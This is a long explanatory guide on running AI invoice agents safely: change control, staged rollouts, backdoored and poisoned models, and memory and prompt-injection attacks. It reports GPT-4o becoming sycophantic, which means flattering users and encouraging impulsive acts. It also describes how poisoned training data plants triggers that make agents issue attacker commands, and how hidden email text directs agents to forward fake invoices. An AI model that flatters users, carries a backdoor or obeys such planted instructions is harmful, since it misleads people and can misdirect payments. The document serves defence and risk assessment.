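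After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced this to a 7 July update to code that ran before the chatbot's own. The update was active for 16 hours and led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. NDTV reports that the code contained instructions to the model. Reviewing only the main prompt is therefore not enough. The invoice firm needs the same approval for anything else that adds text to what the model reads, including a template in program code.

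The orchestrator should load prompts and workflow definitions only from a store that blocks each change until someone other than its author approves it. The firm should also compare the running versions with the approved ones every day, because an administrator or an intruder with access to the server may be able to edit the running versions directly.

### Fixing the model version

Companies often change models, with mixed results. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Among those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 45% said either that performance dropped enough to require rework or that the company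 returned to the old model.

A newer model can do worse than the one it replaces because engineers have adapted their prompts and tools to the old one. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told Marshall that executives often assume a newer model will give better results, but that it often doesn't. For example, an invoice prompt might rely on the old model asking for help when a total looks odd. A more capable model might instead work out a plausible explanation for the total and pay the invoice.

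The firm should therefore request an exact version of the model, where the vendor offers this, and treat any move to another version as a separate change. A product name alone may not identify the version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, under the same name in the year after its launch, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

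A model's answers can change even when the firm specifies an exact version, because the vendor still controls the machines and software that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that intermittently worsened its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025. Customers' first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. If the firm ran a small set of invoices with known correct answers every morning, it would have its own evidence of whether the model's answers had worsened.

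Software between the firm and the model can change too. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that reduced the quality of Claude Code, its coding agent, and affected its toolkit for building other agents. The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly. A firm that built its orchestrator on the toolkit would have needed to control the toolkit's version and settings as well as the model's.

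### Replaying past invoices

In a replay test, the firm runs the changed system on invoices it has already processed. It replaces the payment tool with one that only records requests, so the agent can request a payment but no money moves. The supplier records must be as they were when each invoice arrived, or correct invoices will look wrong if the supplier has since changed banks.

The firm then compares the payee, account and amount with what its staff know to be correct. Comparing them only with the old version's output would count the old version's mistakes as right answers. An agent may act differently on identical input, so running the difficult cases several times also makes sense.

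Replaying five working days of invoices tests a change on 2,000 cases. If the change mishandles 1 invoice in 50, the replay should produce about 40 errors without putting anyone's money at risk, which makes it the cheapest way to find a common fault. But a replay can only find faults that its cases trigger and its checks detect.

For example, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update on standard tasks and then with a small number of users, and both sets of results looked good. However, none of the standard tests measured sycophancy, and the user trial recorded whether people liked the answers, and people may well like flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

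OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which may have weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. A firm should therefore run its replay tests on the exact combination it plans to release, even if it has tested each part separately.

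Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic shipped it on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April.

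Another change instructed the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing found no decline in performance. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction four days after its release. A human reviewer would have had little reason to object to an instruction to be brief. Reviewers can establish who wanted a change and why, but they are poor at predicting how a model will respond.

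A decline of a few per cent is easier to overlook when nobody is watching the agent work. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user who said of the Claude Code episode that quality drops are obvious in interactive use but "silent until 3 tasks downstream" in automated pipelines. If an invoice agent misreads a delivery date, the error might go unnoticed until another agent calculates a late-payment charge.

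The invoice firm's replay set should therefore include both an ordinary week and rare cases such as credit notes, part deliveries, foreign currencies and an invoice left half-finished overnight. Zendesk's *Service Incident October 22 2025* (2025) describes a rollout that caused errors, including duplicate tickets, for a small group of customers with advanced routing rules. A test on typical customers could easily have missed these errors. An experienced clerk should also read a sample of the results, and the firm should be willing to delay the release if the clerk has doubts, even when the scores look good.

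Some faults exist only in the live environment. On 21 April 2026, Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, released code that needed model files nobody had yet loaded onto the live machines. For 27 minutes, Fin could not answer customers reliably (Intercom, 2026).

### How many invoices a 5% stage needs

Before the new version pays anyone, the firm can run it alongside the old one on all 400 of the day's invoices, again with a recorder in place of the payment tool. Engineers then need to check only the invoices on which the two versions disagree, plus a sample of the rest. This requires extra model use but puts no money at risk. It cannot test what happens after a payment, such as how the agent handles a rejection from the bank, so the firm still needs a live stage.

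A 5% stage gives the new version 20 invoices a day, worth €50,000. If the change has a fault that affects 1 invoice in 50, the chance that all 20 are processed correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The firm therefore has only about a 33% chance of seeing the fault on the first day.

To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects 2% of invoices, the firm needs enough invoices for the chance that all of them are correct to fall to 5%. It therefore needs ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) = 148.3, or 149 invoices. At 20 a day, this takes more than seven days.

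| Share of invoices | Invoices a day | Value a day | Chance of a faulty invoice on day one | Day on which the total reaches 149 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | €50,000 | 33% | 8th |
| 10% | 40 | €100,000 | 55% | 4th |
| 25% | 100 | €250,000 | 87% | 2nd |
| 50% | 200 | €500,000 | 98% | 1st |
| 100% | 400 | €1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 1st |

A small stage takes longer to reveal a fault than a large one, but less goes wrong while people are noticing and responding. If that takes three days, a full release produces about 24 faulty invoices worth €60,000, and a 5% stage produces one or two, worth about €3,000 on average.

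A clean first day is weak evidence, because a fault that affected 1 invoice in 7 would still have nearly a 5% chance of affecting none of that day's 20 invoices. The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises every faulty invoice. If the checks catch only half of them, the firm needs 299 invoices, or 15 days.

Large technology companies can move faster because they have more traffic. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a software commentator's blog post, reports that the web-hosting company Vercel gives a change to 5% of its users first and widens it in three steps to half of them, with six hours at each level. If the invoice firm's work arrived evenly around the clock, six hours at 5% would cover only five invoices, with about a 1 in 10 chance of including a faulty one. The firm should therefore base the length of each stage on the number of invoices checked rather than on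 a set number of hours.

paddo adds that a six-hour stage is useless if the problem appears only in complaints three weeks later. Suppliers may not complain until a payment is overdue, so the firm has to check the results itself. At a minute each, a clerk can check all 20 invoices in 20 minutes a day, before the money leaves.

A random 5% of invoices will usually contain many simple bills and few difficult ones, so the firm should add some of each unusual type. It should also leave the rest of the system unchanged during the stage, because otherwise nobody will know which change caused a bad result.

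### Deciding in advance when to go back

A rollback returns the system to an earlier version. The firm should write down the conditions for a rollback before the stage starts, when nobody yet has a stake in the results. For example, it could roll back at once if the agent proposes paying an account that is not in the supplier's record, or requests more payments than there are approved invoices. Knight had no control like the second one, which would have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. For less clear signs, such as a rise in the number of invoices that the agent refers to staff, the firm can pause the stage and investigate.

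OpenAI needed several days to reverse its GPT-4o update. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour, even when trial results look good.

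Automatic rollback can be much faster. In a separate failure on the evening of 21 April 2026, Intercom (2026) released a code change that stopped Fin from answering some conversations for about 8% of customers. Monitoring software detected the problem and reversed all recent releases within 12 minutes. But engineers did not identify the change as the likely trigger because it seemed unrelated to the failure, and about four hours later it went out again in another batch. This time the monitoring software did not detect the problem, and customers had trouble for nearly three more hours. After an automatic rollback, the firm should hold back every change in the batch until someone has shown which one caused the failure.

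Automatic rules also produce false alarms. paddo reports that the payments company Stripe released changes to its payment interfaces 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of them, or 18%. The number of unnecessary reversals was not disclosed. For an invoice firm, a needless rollback causes some delay and takes up an engineer's time, but this is usually worth it to stop a bad payment.

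Rolling back an update can do harm if a firm restores only part of the old system. During the 2012 failure, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which then activated Power Peg on those servers too. A firm should rehearse rolling back the whole recorded combination of model, prompts and settings. It should also plan for payments already sent, because a rollback won't reverse them and staff will have to ask recipients to return the money.

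Urgent changes leave less time for these checks. *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that after a run of technology outages in November 2026, industry specialists suggested companies were rushing changes to fix security flaws found with AI. This link is only a suspicion. An urgent fix may not be able to wait eight days for 149 invoices, but the firm can still get a second approval and run a short replay in an hour or two. If a faulty prompt is causing the emergency, restoring a version with a good record is usually safer than writing a new one in a hurry.

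### Faults that wait for a trigger

The calculation for the 5% stage treats every invoice as equally likely to reveal the fault. But some faults appear only under a particular condition, and until that condition occurs, the system works normally no matter how many invoices it processes. Power Peg went unused for nine years before a flag switched it on. The defect behind Intercom's evening failure had been dormant for several years.

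Engineers can look for accidental triggers by testing unusual conditions, such as the end of the financial year or a session that resumes after a long pause. A deliberate trigger is harder to find because an attacker can choose one that testers are unlikely to try. If a change affects only a supplier that sends one invoice a month, a month-long stage that applies the change to a random 5% of invoices has a 1 in 20 chance of including that supplier's invoice. If the change is set to take effect after the stage ends, the stage will not show its effect at all.

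The second person's approval can catch tampering with a prompt or workflow definition whatever the sample size. An insider who adds an exception for one supplier has to write it down, and a careful approver can see it and ask why it is there. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, so a backdoor in them can pass both approval and staging.

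## Checking the model and the data it was trained on

A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can find a backdoor by reading through them. The invoice firm therefore has to rely on indirect evidence: who trained the model and on what data, how it behaves in tests, and, if the firm has a copy of the weights, what a scanner finds in them.

### How poisoned examples leave a backdoor

A language model learns in two broad stages. In pretraining, its developer trains it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, so that it follows instructions or does a particular job. Poisoned examples can enter at either stage and work in much the same way in both.

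1. The model receives a piece of text and predicts what comes next.
2. Training software compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely.
3. Over many examples, the model picks up the regularities in the text. If an attacker has planted examples in which an unusual feature always comes before a certain response, the model can learn that regularity too.
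4. The unusual feature, which is the trigger, almost never occurs in the clean examples. They therefore give the training software little reason to undo what the model has learned about it.

The finished model therefore behaves normally in any test that leaves out the trigger.

### Where outsiders can add material

Anyone who publishes a web page may be contributing to the pretraining of a future model, and the invoice firm has no say in what a developer collects. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training set. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work by Graf and colleagues, which found that planted content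 can get through realistic systems for collecting web text.

Fine-tuning sets are smaller, and developers often buy them from outside contractors. An attacker could infiltrate a contractor, though Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have studied this possibility less. Whoever fine-tunes a model and offers it for download controls everything in that last round of training. Whoever trains a LoRA adapter, a small file that adjusts a larger model for one job, has the same control. An adapter changes the model, though a firm can easily mistake it for a setting.

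A firm is most likely to overlook its own records as a source of poisoned data. Customer-service tickets, users' ratings and past decisions look like internal data, but customers write the tickets and give the ratings, and suppliers write the invoices that staff decide on. If the firm feeds these records back into training, outsiders are writing part of its training data. An email that an agent only reads while it works is a different problem, because it does not change the model's weights.

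### A fraud classifier with the wrong labels

An attacker can poison models other than language models, and can do so without a trigger. Suppose the invoice firm also has a fraud classifier, a program that estimates how likely each invoice is to be fraudulent. Every month the firm retrains it on the past month's 8,000 invoices, of which staff have labelled 40 as fraud. Someone using a clerk's account changes 10 of those 40 labels to "genuine".

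Only 1 label in 800 is now wrong, but a quarter of the fraud examples are mislabelled. If all ten involved a recent change of bank details, the retrained classifier may learn that such changes are safe and underestimate the fraud risk of every invoice that involves one. The firm's overall accuracy figure will hardly change, because a classifier that labelled every invoice genuine would still be right about 7,960 of the 8,000, or 99.5%. The firm should therefore track the share of known frauds that the classifier catches.

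Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. An undiscovered fraud is recorded as an ordinary payment, so the classifier is trained on it as a genuine one. Loans that will default but have not done so yet cause the same problem for a credit classifier. If clerks see the classifier's score before they decide, their labels will partly repeat its earlier mistakes.

The firm can easily reduce some of this. It can wait 90 days before using an invoice for training, so that complaints have time to arrive. It can require a second person to approve any change from "fraud" to "genuine". It can also have clerks label a random sample each month without seeing the score, which gives it labels that the classifier has not influenced.

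### What 250 documents can do

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of its training data. That would have made large models safer, because they train on more text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining up to then.

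Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

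The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It did not work reliably at any model size with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

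| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern, which matters more to a firm that trains on its own records. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The team got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so renting a model from a large vendor does not protect a firm from bad examples in its own training file. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025),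 a paper on a similar backdoor, describes earlier work in which a few tens of poisoned examples were enough.

In a separate experiment, the team gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training it on clean text only. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into the earlier training. The team had only three such cases and drew no firm rule from them.

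Headlines about "250 documents" tend to leave out the limits of these results. Gibberish is a nuisance to an invoice firm, but it is easy to notice and does not misdirect payments. The team did not test whether its pretraining backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen document into a developer's training set, not the number of documents needed. The company also says that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

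### From gibberish to harmful actions

Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors planted in a model through fine-tuning can survive safety training. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues asked whether a backdoor planted only in pretraining could also survive safety training, and whether it could make an agent do something harmful.

Researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, a successfully poisoned agent issued a command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's machine.

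| Model size (parameters) | Trigger occurs naturally in the user's request | Attacker has to plant the trigger in what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Each percentage is the share of test requests on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. This is a fair measure for an agent that encounters the trigger constantly, but it exaggerates the danger for one that would encounter it once a month.

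The backdoor survived three rounds of clean training almost intact, so a firm that downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on good data cannot assume that it has removed the backdoor. Larger models were more vulnerable at the same percentage of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

The 0.1% dose, though, came to about half a million poisoned documents. The lowest dose tested was 2,500 short documents, or some 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. At that dose the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, again in 32 attempts. This was a single training run with the weaker kind of trigger, so it is not conclusive, but it suggests that making a model take a specific harmful action requires far more poison than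 making it produce gibberish. The figures of 250 documents and 92.7% come from different attacks, so presenting them as one result would be misleading.

### Tracing and filtering the data

A developer can prefer trusted sources, give less weight to anonymous web text, and filter out documents that look suspicious. The 250-document study gives a rough idea of how good a filter must be. If an attacker plants 250 documents and the filter removes 60% of them, 100 are left, too few to work reliably in that experiment. If the attacker plants 2,500, the filter has to remove 96% to leave 100. Filtering therefore forces an attacker to plant more documents, but it doesn't rule out an attack.

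Some poisoned data also contains little for a filter to detect. The poisoned documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues were ordinary prose. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned a response to a trigger that never appeared in the training data.

The invoice firm can check its own fine-tuning set much more thoroughly, because the set is small enough to read. A person who spends a minute on each example can read 5,000 in about 83 hours. The firm should also record where each example came from, who labelled it and which version of the model it was used to train. If a contributor later turns out to be dishonest, the firm can then retrain without that person's examples, since it can't delete them from the finished weights as it would delete rows from a database.

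It also makes sense to limit how many training examples can come from any one customer or supplier. The limit should be a fixed number, say ten, because a percentage would let in more poisoned examples as the training set grew. An attacker with many accounts can get around the limit, and a few tens of examples may be enough to poison the model, so the limit works only if someone also reads the examples.

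The invoice agent's language model may not need retraining at all, unlike the fraud classifier, which has to learn from new cases. Much of the information the agent needs, such as which suppliers bill in two parts, can go into a prompt or a reference document that people can read and correct.

### Testing after each retraining

If the firm does retrain, it needs a fixed set of test cases that is never used for training. Replaying past invoices before a release partly meets this need, but testing a classifier also requires reliable labels. If the test labels come from the same records as the training labels, anyone who corrupts those records corrupts both sets. The firm should take its fraud test cases from completed investigations and store them where the people and software that prepare training data cannot change them.

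Suppose the set holds 200 confirmed frauds. The old classifier caught 180 of them and the retrained one catches 168. This drop of six percentage points could have an innocent cause, so someone should read the cases that the old version caught and the new one missed. If most of them involve changed bank details, the firm knows which labels to examine. It can also retrain without one source of examples, such as the tickets from a single month, and check whether the classifier catches the missed frauds again. Retraining a small classifier may take minutes.

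Such tests find damage to the kinds of cases they contain. A good score is evidence that the model can do the work, but almost no evidence about whether it has a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. When the researchers gave the poisoned agents ordinary command-line tasks without the trigger, none of them issued the harmful command.

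### Scanning the weights

A scanner looks for traces of a backdoor without knowing the trigger or what it does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one for open-weight models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download. It relies on three tendencies of poisoned models:

- They memorise their poisoned examples unusually well, and the scanner can get them to reproduce fragments, sometimes including the trigger.
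- When the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the text, and its answer becomes much more predictable.
- Approximate or incomplete versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact one.

The scanner collects the memorised fragments, tests them for these signs and produces a ranked list of possible triggers. Microsoft tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors its researchers had planted. Microsoft reports that the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms, but the announcement gives no detection rate, so a firm can't tell how much a clean scan should reassure it.

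Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that the firm rents over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it is better suited to finding a backdoor that inserts a particular account number than one that makes the model slightly more lenient with some invoices. Microsoft also says that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

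Adapters need checking too. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before a firm uses them. Model files can also carry ordinary malware that runs when a program loads them. A conventional malware scanner is the right tool for finding it, but a clean scan doesn't show whether the weights have been tampered with.

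There is no reliable way to find every backdoor beforehand, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to request the harmful action. For the invoice firm, that request is for a payment, and software outside the model can refuse it.

### Renting, downloading or fine-tuning

The firm's choice of model source decides which of these checks it can carry out.

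| Source of the model | What the firm can inspect | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by a vendor | The model's answers and requested actions; whatever the vendor publishes | Weights, training data, changes on the vendor's machines |
| Hosted, fine-tuned on the firm's examples | Also its own training examples | Weights and the vendor's training data |
| Downloaded open weights | Weights, with a scanner; the exact file, with a checksum | Usually the training data |
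| Open weights, fine-tuned in-house | Also every fine-tuning example, and the model before and after | Usually the original training data |

Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, argues against hosted models in KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* because outsiders can't see the training data or know whether there is a backdoor. Open weights help only partly, since developers seldom release the full training data and a firm that holds the weights still can't interpret them. The firm does get a file that it can scan and nobody else can change, but it also has to secure the machines and replace the model when a better one appears.

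For an invoice firm without machine-learning specialists, a hosted model with a fixed version is a reasonable choice. The firm can't run the scanner on a hosted model, but the scanner could not have ruled out a backdoor. A firm that downloads a model should get it from the original developer, because a stranger's modified copy has had further training that nobody has vouched for.

### The warning about Chinese models

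On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The foreword compares these models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. One of the report's five findings is that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

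Businesses make substantial use of Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb's assistant uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

According to Bot Mutiny, the report's security finding cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, and an assessment that one new model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Neither shows a planted backdoor, and press accounts of the report don't mention one. The report also has a classified annex. The investigation relied on company records, briefings and existing research, which are unlikely to uncover a hidden trigger in a model's weights.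 In August, Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) relayed the conclusion of Viola Zhou, of the news site Rest of World, that no backdoor has been publicly documented in any major Chinese model.

The closest thing to a backdoor in the public evidence came in October from a test by the security company Hirundo, which asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to write applications for different customers. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that an application for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable than one for a Chinese contractor. Asking for secure code did not remove the difference. Hirundo sells a treatment for the problem, so its figures need some caution. However, Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes a separate test in which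 three of four Chinese models also wrote less secure code when the prompt presented the user as a US government worker.

The model's behaviour changes with a condition, as a backdoored model's does, but this does not show that anyone planted a backdoor. Hirundo says the difference disappeared once it removed the model's political alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. A side effect of political training would explain that at least as well as deliberate sabotage. A firm that lets such a model write code for its orchestrator has reason to worry in either case.

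A model can also be unsafe without a hidden trigger. In a US government evaluation reported in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The evaluation is more than a year old and covers older models, but this weakness is a more immediate concern than a hypothetical trigger for a firm whose agents read emails from strangers.

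Avoiding Chinese models may be harder than it sounds. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research which found that a country-of-origin label can hide which earlier models a product builds on. Cursor, an American coding tool, based its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Bot Mutiny reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen recommend a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. Without waiting for Congress, the invoice firm can ask its vendor which base model the product uses and who fine-tuned it.

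The firm can also use the method of the October tests, whatever country its model comes from. It takes a few hundred past invoices, changes one detail in each that should not matter, such as the supplier's country or the firm's own name, and runs both versions through the agent several times. If the agent approves one version more often than the other, the firm has found a condition that affects payments and can investigate it. The test covers only the details the firm thinks to change.

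## Protecting the documents, records and memory the system reads

A model with no hidden fault will still pay the wrong account if the supplier record it uses contains the wrong account number. Outsiders write much of what the invoice agent reads, and while the firm can refuse a suspicious software package, it has to read its suppliers' invoices.

### False facts, hidden instructions and saved notes

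Bad material can mislead the agent about a fact, give it an instruction, or leave a note in its memory for later.

| Effect | What goes in | What the agent does | How long it lasts | How the firm might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | A wrong account number in a supplier's record | Follows the firm's instructions correctly and requests a payment to the wrong account | Until someone corrects the record | The supplier complains, or the number differs from an independent copy |
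| Hidden instruction | A sentence addressed to the agent in an email or attachment | Treats the sentence as part of its task | One task for an email; every task that uses it for a shared guide | The agent requests an action that the task does not need |
| Saved note | An email that leads the agent to store a false fact or rule | Relies on the note in later tasks | Until someone deletes the note or it expires | A review finds a note with no genuine source |

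A clerk who checks an email may not see a prompt injection in it. The mail program displays the formatted message, but the orchestrator may pass the model the underlying text, which can include words too small or pale to read and characters that screens don't display.

One email can have more than one of these effects. A hidden instruction in it might lead the agent to save a false account number, and the agent might use that number for a payment a month later, in a task whose own documents are all genuine. Someone investigating the payment would find no trace of the email in that day's work.

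### Companies that ask to be remembered

The clearest public evidence of real attempts to manipulate AI memory comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had searched 60 days of email traffic for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. They found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that tried to plant a memory favourable to the company.

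Companies typically put these links behind a button offering an AI summary of a web page. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also contained whole passages of advertising copy. All the companies were genuine businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools whose makers promote them as a way to appear in more AI answers.

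Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone bought anything as a result. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that several behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. The count covers only links in the email that Microsoft reviewed, so it is not an estimate of how common the practice is on the web.

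A planted preference would be hard for the invoice firm to spot. Microsoft gives the fictional example of a finance chief who clicks a summary button and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company behind the button, and the finance chief signs a contract worth millions.

Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also advises security teams to search emails, chat messages and click records for links that open an assistant with a prompt about remembering or trusting a source. A match in the click records shows that an employee opened the link, but someone has to check that employee's saved memories to find out whether the prompt worked.

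### An invoice with a message for the agent

In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an invoice fraud campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked their companies' accounts departments for nearly $50,000. The sender supported the request with a fake invoice and a made-up exchange with the software company ServiceNow. These emails were meant to fool staff, but an AI agent could also accept the invoice as genuine.

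A campaign the following month targeted both staff and agents. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's report on it, dated 26 October, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) relays the details. The emails appeared to come from the founder or chief executive of the recipient's company. They asked for about $88,000 on behalf of a real-looking cybersecurity supplier and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Most recipients were financial controllers.

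The emails contained hidden instructions for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its invoice to an address that appeared to belong to the company's accounts-payable process. The attack could work without that agent paying anyone, because an invoice forwarded from the controller's mailbox could look as though the controller had already seen it, and the clerk or agent who received it might then pay.

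Trent reports no case of a real agent acting on the instruction. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised it and advised reporting the email. These results are mildly reassuring, but summarising an email is less risky than managing a mailbox with permission to forward messages.

Other evidence from 2026 also shows many attempts and few known successes. In May, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) counted a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells email security, so it has no commercial reason to play the threat down. In June, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the prompt injections Sublime had seen in real use tried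 to make AI security tools judge a malicious email harmless. A Sublime engineer told IT Brew of one such tactic: "We did not see it work".

Attackers have since widened their targets. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October Barracuda, another security company, found phishing emails designed to manipulate both employees and their AI assistants. The invoice firm should expect such emails, though there is little evidence yet that they have cost an accounts department money.

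### How often planted notes take hold

An attack on an agent's memory succeeds only if the agent saves the false note, then later retrieves it and acts on it.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent poisoned emails to five kinds of agent running on four models. In one example, an email claimed that a colleague's address had changed, and the agent later sent that colleague's mail to the attacker. The agents saved the planted material about 98% of the time, and it later influenced their behaviour about 60% of the time on average. The researchers attribute this to a lack of security rules governing memory, since current agents tend to keep something from every interaction.

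Agents that save less are harder to poison. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 test cases. Both ran GPT-OSS-120B with the agent's default settings. The researchers planted false material in emails, web pages, files and other things the agents read, then checked what each agent had saved. In a separate session, they asked a related question to see whether the saved note changed the agent's behaviour.

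| Agent | False material saved | Saved notes that later changed behaviour | Both steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | About 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | About 43% |

The last column is the product of the two rates for each type of attack, averaged across the types. Hermes was about eight times as easy to poison as OpenClaw, although both used the same model. Hermes saves notes more freely and loads them automatically at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw consults memory only when the agent decides to search it. A firm can therefore reduce the danger considerably by changing how its agent uses memory, even if it keeps the same model. The agent will then recall less, which matters most on long jobs.

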